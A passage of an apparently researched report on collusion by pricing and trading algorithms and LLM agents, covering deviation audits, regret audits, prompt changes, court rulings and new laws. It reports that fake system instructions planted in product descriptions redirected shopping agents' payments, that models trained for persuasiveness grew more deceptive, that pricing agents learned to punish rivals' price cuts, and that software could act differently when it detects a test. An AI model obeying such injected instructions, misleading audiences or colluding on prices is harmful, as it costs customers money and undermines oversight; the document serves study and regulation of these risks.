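Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest descriptions. Some contained invented awards or reviews, and others contained fake system instructions to choose the business being described. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may lack these weaknesses or have different ones.

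### Learning to mislead an audience

In most of the markets described so far, customers lose out when rivals compete too little. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examine a harm caused by competition itself. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer.

A model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, explained what they thought and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular version and, in one of their two methods, on the readers' comments too. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used another model, GPT-4o, to check the results for false or misleading claims.

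These are the results for the method that used the comments:

| Task and model | How often the trained version beat the original | Misleading or false messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
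| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the stated death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's best-known figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. The 189% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's disinformation fell. The paper also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. With about 1,000 products, a 14% rise means roughly three more misleading pitches, which is less than the difference between repeated checks of the same untrained model's pitches.

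The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. The evidence is strongest for Qwen's social media posts, where about 30 more in every 1,000 contained false information.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 520 times, or 56%, almost exactly as often as the simulated readers did. But this doesn't show that false claims made the pitches more persuasive, since most of the pitches contained none. The simulated readers also couldn't check a claim or leave a bad review after buying the product. Real customers can do both, which could make lying less profitable.

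If AI agents do the buying, a seller can test product descriptions on the same model that shoppers use, instead of on a simulated customer. It could try thousands of descriptions and keep whichever sells best, whether or not it is accurate.

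## Testing for collusion and preventing it

A high price doesn't show why it is high. Tran and Yu trained several pairs of pricing agents from the same small language model, and two kinds of pair came to charge $2 for a product that cost $1 to supply. Both kinds earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so a price or profit index can't distinguish them. The researchers then made one seller cut its price by 10%. In one kind of pair, the rival matched the cut, and the cut lost money. In the other, the rival kept charging $2, and the cut was profitable.

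Only the sellers that matched cuts were enforcing a cartel. A fixed markup or a learning error can also produce a high index.

### Cutting a price in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu's audit, from October 2026, tests for enforcement in four steps:

1. Two agents play until the researchers have a market to test. The researchers save everything, including the agents' price histories and notes.
2. They copy the market. In the copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single round, and then let it choose freely again.
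3. Both versions continue with the same random draws, so the agents should give the same answers until the price cut changes what they see.
4. The researchers compare the rival's prices in the two versions.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the researchers cut one seller's price to $1.63 in the copy. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of $1 for each $1 cut.

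In this market, even a seller that cares only about its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut, lowering its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the rival's cut. A response above zero therefore isn't enough to show punishment. Tran and Yu look for a response larger than this range and check whether the price cut was profitable over the following rounds.

Keeping the random draws the same is harder with commercial models. Two identical copies of a trading market gave the same answers 94% to 98% of the time with a model the researchers ran themselves, but only 23% to 45% of the time through OpenAI's service. The mismatch adds noise to the comparison but doesn't favour either result.

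### Placebos, changes of scale and agents told to punish

Like many of the earlier experiments, the audit compares the agents with control agents that have no reason to collude, such as a seller told that only the current round counts or a trader with no rivals.

Another check multiplies every price and cost by ten, as if the market had switched to a smaller currency unit. Any equilibrium, collusive or not, keeps the same index, but the index changes for a seller that always adds 50 cents to its cost. When the product costs $1, the competitive markup is about 47 cents, so this seller looks competitive. When it costs $10, the competitive markup is $4.73, far more than the seller's 50 cents.

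For trading, the researchers changed the amount of noise trading instead. Informed traders should place larger orders when there is more noise to hide them, but two agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, hardly changed their order sizes. Their index was −5.10 in a market with little noise and 1.37 in one with a lot, so similar behavior looked like fierce competition in the first market and collusion in the second.

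Finally, the researchers tested agents told to punish deviations. Qwen3-8B sellers were instructed to hold the cartel price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. They responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. The test worked less well for traders who could see only the total of all orders. These traders often punished random noise, and their response to a real deviation was too small to distinguish from zero. A negative result in such a market is therefore weak evidence that nobody is punishing.

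### Which agents punished

These are some of the results from the pricing game:

| Agents | Price index | Rival's response per unit of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 |
| Small language model trained against its own copies | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Same model trained against a rival that copied its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Same model trained against a rival that often cheated | 1.16 | 1.00 |
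| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 1.86 | 0.09 |

(The Q-learners and Qwen3-8B faced the most profitable one-round cut, and the others a 10% cut.)

The Q-learners' response to undercutting confirms what Calvano and colleagues found, but the programs respond to price increases as well. When the researchers raised one seller's price by 10%, the rival also cut its own, by 1.26 per unit. The programs seem to react to any departure from their usual prices.

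In the trading experiment mentioned earlier, where the Q-learners didn't punish deviations, a trader who deviated gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. In the low-noise market where Dou and colleagues had reported punishment, rivals responded, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

The small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to choose prices that had earned more. When trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents whatever its rival did. When trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned not to undercut, because the rival would match any cut in the next round. But it never learned to match cuts, because that rival never cut first. Two copies trained this way therefore kept prices high without either one enforcing them.

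The cheating rival charged the cartel price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half of the rounds. Trained against this rival, the model learned to copy its opponent's last price. When two copies of the model played against each other, each matched the other's cuts, although the training had rewarded only doing well against a cheater. A firm's software could therefore enforce a cartel without anyone intending it, particularly if the firm's competitor uses the same model.

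This happened in only four of nine training runs, and narrowly in two of them. Even in those four, enforcement was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were generally still profitable, although cuts of 20% lost money.

A price war would have deterred the cheating rival and earned about 5% more than matching its cuts, but the model never learned to start one. In each run it tried a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced a war in one of every ten responses to cheating, the model learned to start one in all four runs, though in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those in training. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but with 30 times as much experience.

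Of nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched 10% cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. No trading model punished rivals without instructions to do so. Two of 140 tests were positive, and about three would be expected by chance.

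### What remains in dispute about language models

Fish and colleagues inferred punishment from how closely a seller's price followed its rival's last price and from what the agents wrote about price wars. Tran and Yu show that the price pattern can appear without punishment. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-20b, Fish and colleagues' instructions, changed to count only profit from the current round. Its price moved by 0.21 for each unit change in its rival's last price, twice the figure for GPT-4, although punishing the rival could not raise the current round's profit. The price comparison also fails when prices don't change, as in most rounds with the sellers that charged $2.

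Reading agents' written reasoning is also not a reliable test for collusion. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its answers and did match price cuts, but some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of their answers and never punished a cut.

Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so none of this shows that Fish and colleagues were wrong about it. Replacing the agents' notes did change GPT-4's prices, though the notes can't show how a rival would have responded to a real price cut. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that more capable models may punish more often, but gpt-oss-20b did not punish more often when set to the same level of reasoning effort.

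It is also debatable whether matching a price cut is punishment. Tran and Yu count any response that makes cheating unprofitable as punishment, whatever rule produces it. A shop that promises to match any lower price could qualify, even if the owner has never thought about deterring rivals. For GPT-5.2, the verdict depends on the size of the response, because price cuts lost about as much money in a small placebo test where the rival's goal covered only the current round.

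The audit also has practical limits. A rival that punishes only lasting price cuts would pass a one-round test. An authority needs a copy of the software and a realistic market to run it in. The software could also behave differently if it detected the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

### Checking whether a seller could have earned more

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing the data that a seller's software records while it is in use. Their audit measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices while everything else in the market stayed the same. For each price that the seller used, the auditor looks for the one replacement that would have earned the most:

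regret = average of (profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price)

Suppose two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market both charge the cartel price of about $1.93. Either could have earned 22% more by charging $1.66, so both have high regret and fail the audit. A seller whose software stopped trying low prices too early would fail for the same reason. The audit therefore catches some learning errors as well as cartels, but doesn't show which it has caught.

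The auditor looks for a replacement for each price separately, which can catch sellers that pass a simpler test. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes a test that compares its profit with that of the best single price. But it fails the stricter test, because it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

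The auditor needs to know each price, how much the seller sold at that price, and how likely the software was to choose it. To estimate sales at prices the software rarely chose, the auditor gives those results more weight. If the software charges $8 in 1% of rounds, each sale at $8 counts as 100.

This takes a lot of data. The paper's formula for a sufficient number of rounds is

2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × p ÷ ε)² × (1 ÷ q + 1)²

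where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, ε the margin of error, α the accepted chance of a wrong result, and q the lowest probability of choosing any price. With ten prices, a 1% minimum probability for each, a 5% chance of error and a margin of 5% of the highest price, the answer is about 6.8 billion rounds. A shop with a million customers a day, each counted as a round, would need almost 19 years. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but small shops would still struggle.

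*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller sometimes charge every price. For prices the seller has never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of $2 always charges $8 and sells to half of its visitors, earning $3 per visitor. The auditor assumes that every visitor would have bought at $7, for a profit of $5 per visitor. The seller fails the audit unless it tries lower prices and shows that they earn less.

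Passing shows only that the seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones for some plausible cost. A seller that charges the cartel price of $1.93 would pass if its unit cost could be $1.53, even if its real cost is $1. In the 2025 paper, Q-learners whose prices were above the competitive level failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range of possible costs was too wide. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

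The audit catches some high prices that involve no punishment. The seller in the earlier example who tossed a coin between $10 and $5 would fail, because charging $8 every day would have earned much more against a rival at $9. But the audit would probably miss the effect of unequal repricing speeds. In the earlier example where one seller reprices weekly and the other hourly, the weekly seller's regret is less than 0.5% of its profit.

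A seller can also fail the test just because its software is bad at finding profitable prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain. That is reasonable for a large online retailer, but harsh on a shop that uses a simple markup.

### Changing an agent's instructions

A firm or a regulator could also try to change how the agents behave before they settle on high prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested several ways to do this with DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' market. Most of these results use their P1 instructions, which tell agents not to undermine profitability. The last row uses P2, which includes the reminder that lower prices usually sell more:

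| Change | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty taken from profits | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |
| P2 instead of P1 | $1.40 | −0.17 | 2 of 7 |

The warning lowered the average price by 15 cents, while the reminder and the other changes in P2 lowered it by 33 cents. Telling an agent how to compete may therefore work better than telling it that someone is watching. But P2 pushed prices below the competitive level. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, they would earn about 39% less under P2 than under P1, so few firms would choose P2.

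The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents didn't know about it and saw only lower profits. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took about 5% of their profits on average. To calculate it, a regulator would need to know the competitive and cartel prices, which are easy to work out in a simulation but not in a real market.

Adding a third seller, like changing a platform's ranking rules, alters the market rather than the agents. The index for the three-seller market isn't fully comparable with the others, because the extra seller lowers the competitive price to about $1.38.

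These effect sizes are rough because each condition had only seven runs of one model. Garra tested whether P1 and P2 still led to different prices after each change, not whether the change itself lowered prices. Prices under P2 were actually slightly higher with the warning, at $1.45 instead of $1.40, though this may be chance.

Telling an agent to care only about the current round lowers its prices if the prospect of later profits is keeping them high. In Tran and Yu's experiments, this instruction reduced GPT-5.2's price index from 1.23 to 0.01. Qwen3-8B's index rose from 1.86 to 2.16, and Qwen3-32B's fell only from 0.96 to 0.90. The Qwen models' high prices seem to have come from habit rather than from a long-term strategy that the instruction could remove.

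### Changing how agents learn

Training the small language model to ignore later profits had a similar effect. Against the rival that copied its last price, it learned to charge the competitive price instead of the cartel price. But it also earned 29% less than the version that took later profits into account, so a firm would give up profit by training its model this way.

When high profits come from a learning error, it can help to also update the estimates for actions not taken, as described earlier. This reduced the index of Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders from 0.86 to −0.10, but it works only if the software can calculate what those actions would have earned. According to Hartline and colleagues, Chassang and Ortner propose attaching a monitoring program to a firm's pricing software to keep the software's regret low.

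Weakening the punishment for price cuts doesn't necessarily lower prices. Tran and Yu took a model that had learned to match price cuts and trained it further against its own copies. The copies' responses to a cut faded, and a 10% cut became slightly profitable. But both sellers still charged $2. They had charged $2 in every training session, so they never learned that a cut would be profitable.

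A much easier change had a larger effect. The researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompts of 19 trained versions of the small model, and 12 of them charged exactly that price in at least 90% of rounds. Most of the 12 had been charging $2. The researchers tested one version with 1.70 instead, and it typically charged $1.69. A software vendor could raise prices the same way, by putting a high reference price in every client's instructions.

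## What competition law and market rules can reach

A software vendor that gave all its clients the same high reference price would not necessarily break cartel law. That would depend more on whether the clients had agreed to follow that price than on the prices that resulted.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts take this to require an agreement, which can be unspoken but needs a "meeting of minds". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. Such cooperation usually involves some contact, such as telling a rival about a planned price rise.

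Both systems let a firm watch its rivals and respond to them, so tacit collusion is mostly legal.

### Four ways to reach the same price

Suppose two sellers' software keeps both their lamps at $40, when competition would have brought them down to $30. The legal position depends on how this came about:

| How the price came about | Does cartel law apply? |
|---|---|
| The sellers agreed on $40 and programmed their software to charge it | Yes |
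| Both follow recommendations from the same vendor | Only if there is evidence that they agreed or knowingly cooperated |
| Each programmed its software to follow the other's price | Usually not |
| Each program learned to charge $40 on its own | No, on the usual reading |

Sellers who agree to fix prices break the law even if they use software to do it. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and using pricing software to carry out the agreement.

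When competitors use the same vendor, it can be harder to establish what each of them agreed to. The Lithuanian travel-booking system Eturas sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

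When a firm designs its own software to lead or follow rivals, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also turn to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't always require an agreement. Only the FTC can enforce this law, and its Section 5 case against Amazon's Project Nessie has yet to go to trial.

### Two courts and the same hotel software

Guests of casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate lawsuits over Cendyn's software, which recommends room prices. Both appeals concerned whether to dismiss the case before the parties exchanged evidence. At that stage, judges assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and ask whether they make an illegal agreement plausible, so neither court decided what the software did.

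In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. The guests had claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's prices, but they dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for the software, taken together, restrained trade because prices had risen.

The court rejected this because the licences did not limit how hotels could compete. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. If the hotels learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start selling late check-out, but each still has a reason to offer a better deal than the others.

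The guests had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The judges said that sharing such data might change their analysis. They also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding control over its prices. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objected that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, although experts agree that such software can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

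In Atlantic City, the guests did claim that the software combined the hotels' confidential data. According to their complaint, it continuously collected each hotel's current prices and occupancy, calculated recommendations from everyone's data, and uploaded them to the hotels' systems. Each hotel allegedly knew that its rivals were doing the same. The hotels could override the recommendations, but Cendyn scored them on how often they did so, and they allegedly accepted 90% of them.

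The Third Circuit revived this case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, on 29 July 2026. Similar hotel prices weren't enough on their own, because US courts also require "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or behaviour that would make little sense without an agreement. The judges found several in the complaint, including the exchange of confidential data and the hotels' failure to cut prices as their rooms emptied.

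Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble. Suppose a room costs $30 to clean and its guest typically loses $100 in the casino. The hotel then earns $150 by selling the room for $80 rather than leaving it empty. Yet the complaint alleges that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019, at prices 25% higher.

The court went too far in saying it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping their prices up. US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same three years, which could explain a good part of the increase. Software that has stopped trying low prices could also leave rooms empty without any agreement between the hotels. The hotels can raise these explanations later, when the guests have to prove their claims.

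The rulings differ partly because the courts answered different questions. The Ninth Circuit asked whether separate licences restrained trade, and the Third Circuit asked whether the complaint plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels. They also disagreed about the high acceptance rate, which the Third Circuit thought supported an inference of agreement. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds doing so convenient.

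Lawyers disagree about how much conflict remains. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a possible conflict that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. Holland & Knight (2026) instead describes an emerging consensus that claims can survive if plaintiffs allege that rivals gave the vendor confidential data to pool, and fail otherwise. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* adds that the key question is whether each firm knows that its data affects the prices recommended to its rivals, since supplying confidential data is not by itself the problem.

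The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC. If a man named Bob can't legally collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell each firm what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. The test works well for a shared vendor, but it doesn't cover two programs that learn separately, because no intermediary collects the firms' plans or tells them what to charge.

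### The RealPage settlement

The US government's case against RealPage, the largest US supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings, also centres on confidential data. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. The plaintiffs claim that landlords agreed to share data through RealPage and to use software that aligned their rents. They also accuse RealPage of using its confidential data to monopolise the market for this software.

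One concern was a set of "guardrails", rules that could override the normal recommendations and tended to push rents up. Suppose a guardrail lets a rent rise by 5% in a week but fall by only 1%. If demand rises one week and falls back to its old level the next, a $2,000 rent goes up to $2,100 and then down to $2,079.

RealPage and the department reached a proposed settlement in November 2025. Its main terms would change what the software can use and do:

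- When recommending a rent, it can generally use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease.
- Its existing models can't estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limits on rent changes must be the same in both directions.

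Under the settlement, a monitor would check RealPage's compliance for three years. The settlement includes no fines or damages, and RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, according to Real Estate News (2025). PolicyRisk's *DOJ Clamps Down on RealPage's Rent-Hiking Algorithm Shenanigans* (2026) reports that the court had not yet approved the settlement in May 2026. The case against the landlords has continued separately, and the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) sets out a June agreement with one of them.

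These terms directly address the alleged data sharing and guardrails, but they would not stop landlords' programs from learning to keep rents high by watching public listings. The Q-learners in the pricing experiments needed only each other's past prices to learn to keep prices high.

### New laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) covers pricing tools in every industry. It applies to any method used by two or more firms that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. This is broad enough to include software that uses only public prices, and perhaps a language model that two sellers separately ask for advice.

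Using a tool that recommends prices is not illegal in itself. A firm breaks the law if it uses or supplies the tool as part of a conspiracy, or if it coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. The law doesn't define coercion, so courts may have to decide whether a vendor coerces clients by scoring them on how often they override its recommended prices.

An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have banned pricing algorithms that used or were trained on competitors' non-public data, but the final law dropped this ban. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* objects that the law may prohibit little that was legal before, because it still requires conspiracy or coercion.

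California's change to court procedure may matter more. People suing under the state's competition law now need only describe facts that make an agreement plausible, without including facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter standard for federal claims, although the Third Circuit also required only plausibility. The lower standard gives more plaintiffs access to a vendor's code and data, which they usually need to prove their case.

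New York's law covers only rents, but requires less proof of an agreement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations, the law treats this as an illegal agreement, even without proof that the landlord had any contact with its rivals or that rents rose.

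The law could therefore penalise a landlord whose software recommended a lower rent, but it would not apply to one whose own program learned only from its own results to keep rents high.

RealPage sued to block New York's law before it took effect in December 2025. It argues that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech by banning advice, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*. New York asked the court to dismiss the suit in January 2026, and RealPage opposed the request in February.

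### Collective dominance in the EU

EU law has a possible route to tacit collusion that doesn't require an agreement. Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together. In its September guidelines, the European Commission (2026) confirms that this collective dominance can come from tacit coordination. It looks for four conditions:

1. The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate.
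2. Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
3. A firm that breaks away can expect a reaction that makes doing so unprofitable.
4. Other competitors and customers can't undermine the arrangement.

Algorithms could help satisfy the first two. According to the guidelines, software from a platform or another outside company may help even quite different firms coordinate, and AI may make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. The Commission says that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. However, firms that share a pricing algorithm are not automatically dominant.

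The third condition resembles the definition of collusion based on punishment. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone retaliated, because the prospect of a return to normal competition can be enough. A deviation test on the firms' software could be useful evidence. Sellers whose programs had failed to learn that lower prices would be more profitable would probably not meet the condition, since nothing would deter them from cutting prices.

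The law is less clear when a program has learned to retaliate but its owner doesn't know. The guidelines describe firms aware that rivals would respond to a price cut. A court would have to decide whether a firm can be "aware" of something only its software has learned.

Even then, dominance is legal, so the Commission must also prove an abuse. These guidelines explain only abuses that exclude competitors, such as selling below cost to drive them out. Charging customers too much can also be an abuse, but the guidelines don't set out how to assess it. Authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, so it is not yet a tested solution.

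### Market manipulation and intent

Securities law can punish a trader who has no agreement with anyone else, but in the United States it usually requires evidence of the trader's state of mind. One provision prohibits trades that move a price if their purpose is to get others to buy or sell. The general fraud rule requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. Futures law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades.

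Prosecutors can find this intent in the instructions for an ordinary program. Michael Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted the software to act "like a decoy". Coscia was the first person convicted under the US spoofing law, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

A learning program might find the same strategy without such instructions. Suppose its owner tells it only to maximise profit. While exploring, it places a large sell order, the price falls by two cents, and it buys 1,000 shares before cancelling the order. This saves $20, so the program becomes more likely to do it again. Nobody planned to cancel the order, and current law doesn't treat the program as a person who can have intentions.

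The firm that owns the program could still be liable. If its monitoring system kept flagging the cancelled orders and the firm let the program continue, a court might call that reckless. A regulator could also punish the firm for poor supervision, which is easier to prove than fraud.

EU law relies less on intent. The Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about an asset, and specifically includes algorithmic trading. A regulator can therefore fine a firm for what its program did. Criminal cases for manipulation still generally require intent. The UK kept this regulation, with changes, after leaving the EU.

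None of this fits collusion between informed traders very well. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, the programs earned more by placing smaller orders, and a small, genuine order doesn't obviously mislead anyone. The programs that created bubbles and then sold to momentum traders would be closer to manipulation, particularly under the EU's approach.

Competition law is more likely to apply to wide spreads. In the 1990s, dealers on the US Nasdaq market avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept many spreads at 25 cents or more. The Justice Department's evidence included recorded phone calls in which dealers pressured others who had broken the convention. Market-making programs like those in Colliard and colleagues' experiments would leave no such recordings.

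### Rules for firms that trade with algorithms

Financial regulators also set rules that apply before anything goes wrong. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block oversized or clearly mistaken orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million for breaking this rule in its 2012 trading accident. The people mainly responsible for designing stock-trading algorithms at brokerage firms must also pass an exam and register.

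EU rules are more detailed and require firms to test an algorithm before using it, monitor its trading in real time, be able to cancel all its orders at once, and review their systems every year. Regulators can ask for a description of a firm's strategies. The UK's rules developed from the same EU law. The UK banking regulator also expects banks to keep a list of their algorithms and make a senior manager responsible for them.

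These rules are designed mainly to prevent faulty orders, disorderly markets and manipulation by a single firm. A market-making program could pass all the usual tests and still learn to keep its spread wide when it meets a rival's program. Neither firm could easily test for this alone, because neither has the other's software.

### Proposals for closing the gap

The most direct proposal is to make firms liable for prices above the competitive level even without an agreement. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1969 that tacit collusion should count as an agreement, because sellers who keep prices high in the expectation that others will do the same have in effect accepted each other's offer. Another scholar, Donald Turner, had objected in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react.

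Turner's objection is weaker when software sets prices, because a court can order a firm to change its code. Harrington's proposal to ban certain pricing algorithms, rather than high prices themselves, relies on this. But such a ban is hard to write without also prohibiting ordinary price-following. For example, a rule that matches the cheapest rival's price passes that rival's price cuts on to customers, but it also follows the rival's increases.

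Banning only price increases would not solve this, since rivals also raise prices together when their costs rise. If wholesale petrol becomes 5 cents more expensive, every station has a reason to charge more. A court would have to work out how much of an increase was due to costs.

Authorities could instead require firms to test their software before using it. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) propose running pricing agents in simulated markets with differently worded instructions. In their experiment, two agents running on Google's Gemini each chose how much of two products to make. The agents divided the products between them after two rounds when told to be efficient, but had only partly specialised after five when told to beat their competitor.

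This is a small experiment, and firms may specialise simply because it lowers their costs. A more basic problem with testing is that collusion depends on both sides. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs lost most of their extra profit when they faced unfamiliar rivals. A program that colludes with its own copy in a test could therefore be harmless in the real market, and one that passes could learn to collude later. Regulators could repeat the tests and use a varied set of rival programs, but small firms might struggle to afford this.

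Limits on what data software can use are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a vendor's program uses confidential rents without deciding what a fair rent would be. But such limits don't affect programs that collude using public prices. They could also help a cartel in some markets by taking away data that improves forecasts. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker which found that better forecasts of demand give firms more reason to undercut each other when customers are willing to pay a lot.

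A stricter rule would hide rivals' public prices from software, but it would also prevent firms from matching price cuts they couldn't see. In the language-model experiments, hiding prices usually increased competition.

The law could also require firms to explain how their software sets prices. Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose the instructions they give to language models, and whether the models can see competitors' information or interact with other agents. A separate New York law already requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*, but that notice doesn't show whether rival sellers are coordinating.

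Publishing the instructions that sellers give their pricing agents could make collusion easier. A seller that read "never start a price war, but match every cut" in a competitor's instructions would know it could safely raise its price. Disclosing the instructions only to the regulator would therefore be better. Even then, the regulator might learn little from them, since the instructions that led GPT-4 to near-cartel profits mentioned neither cooperation nor punishment.
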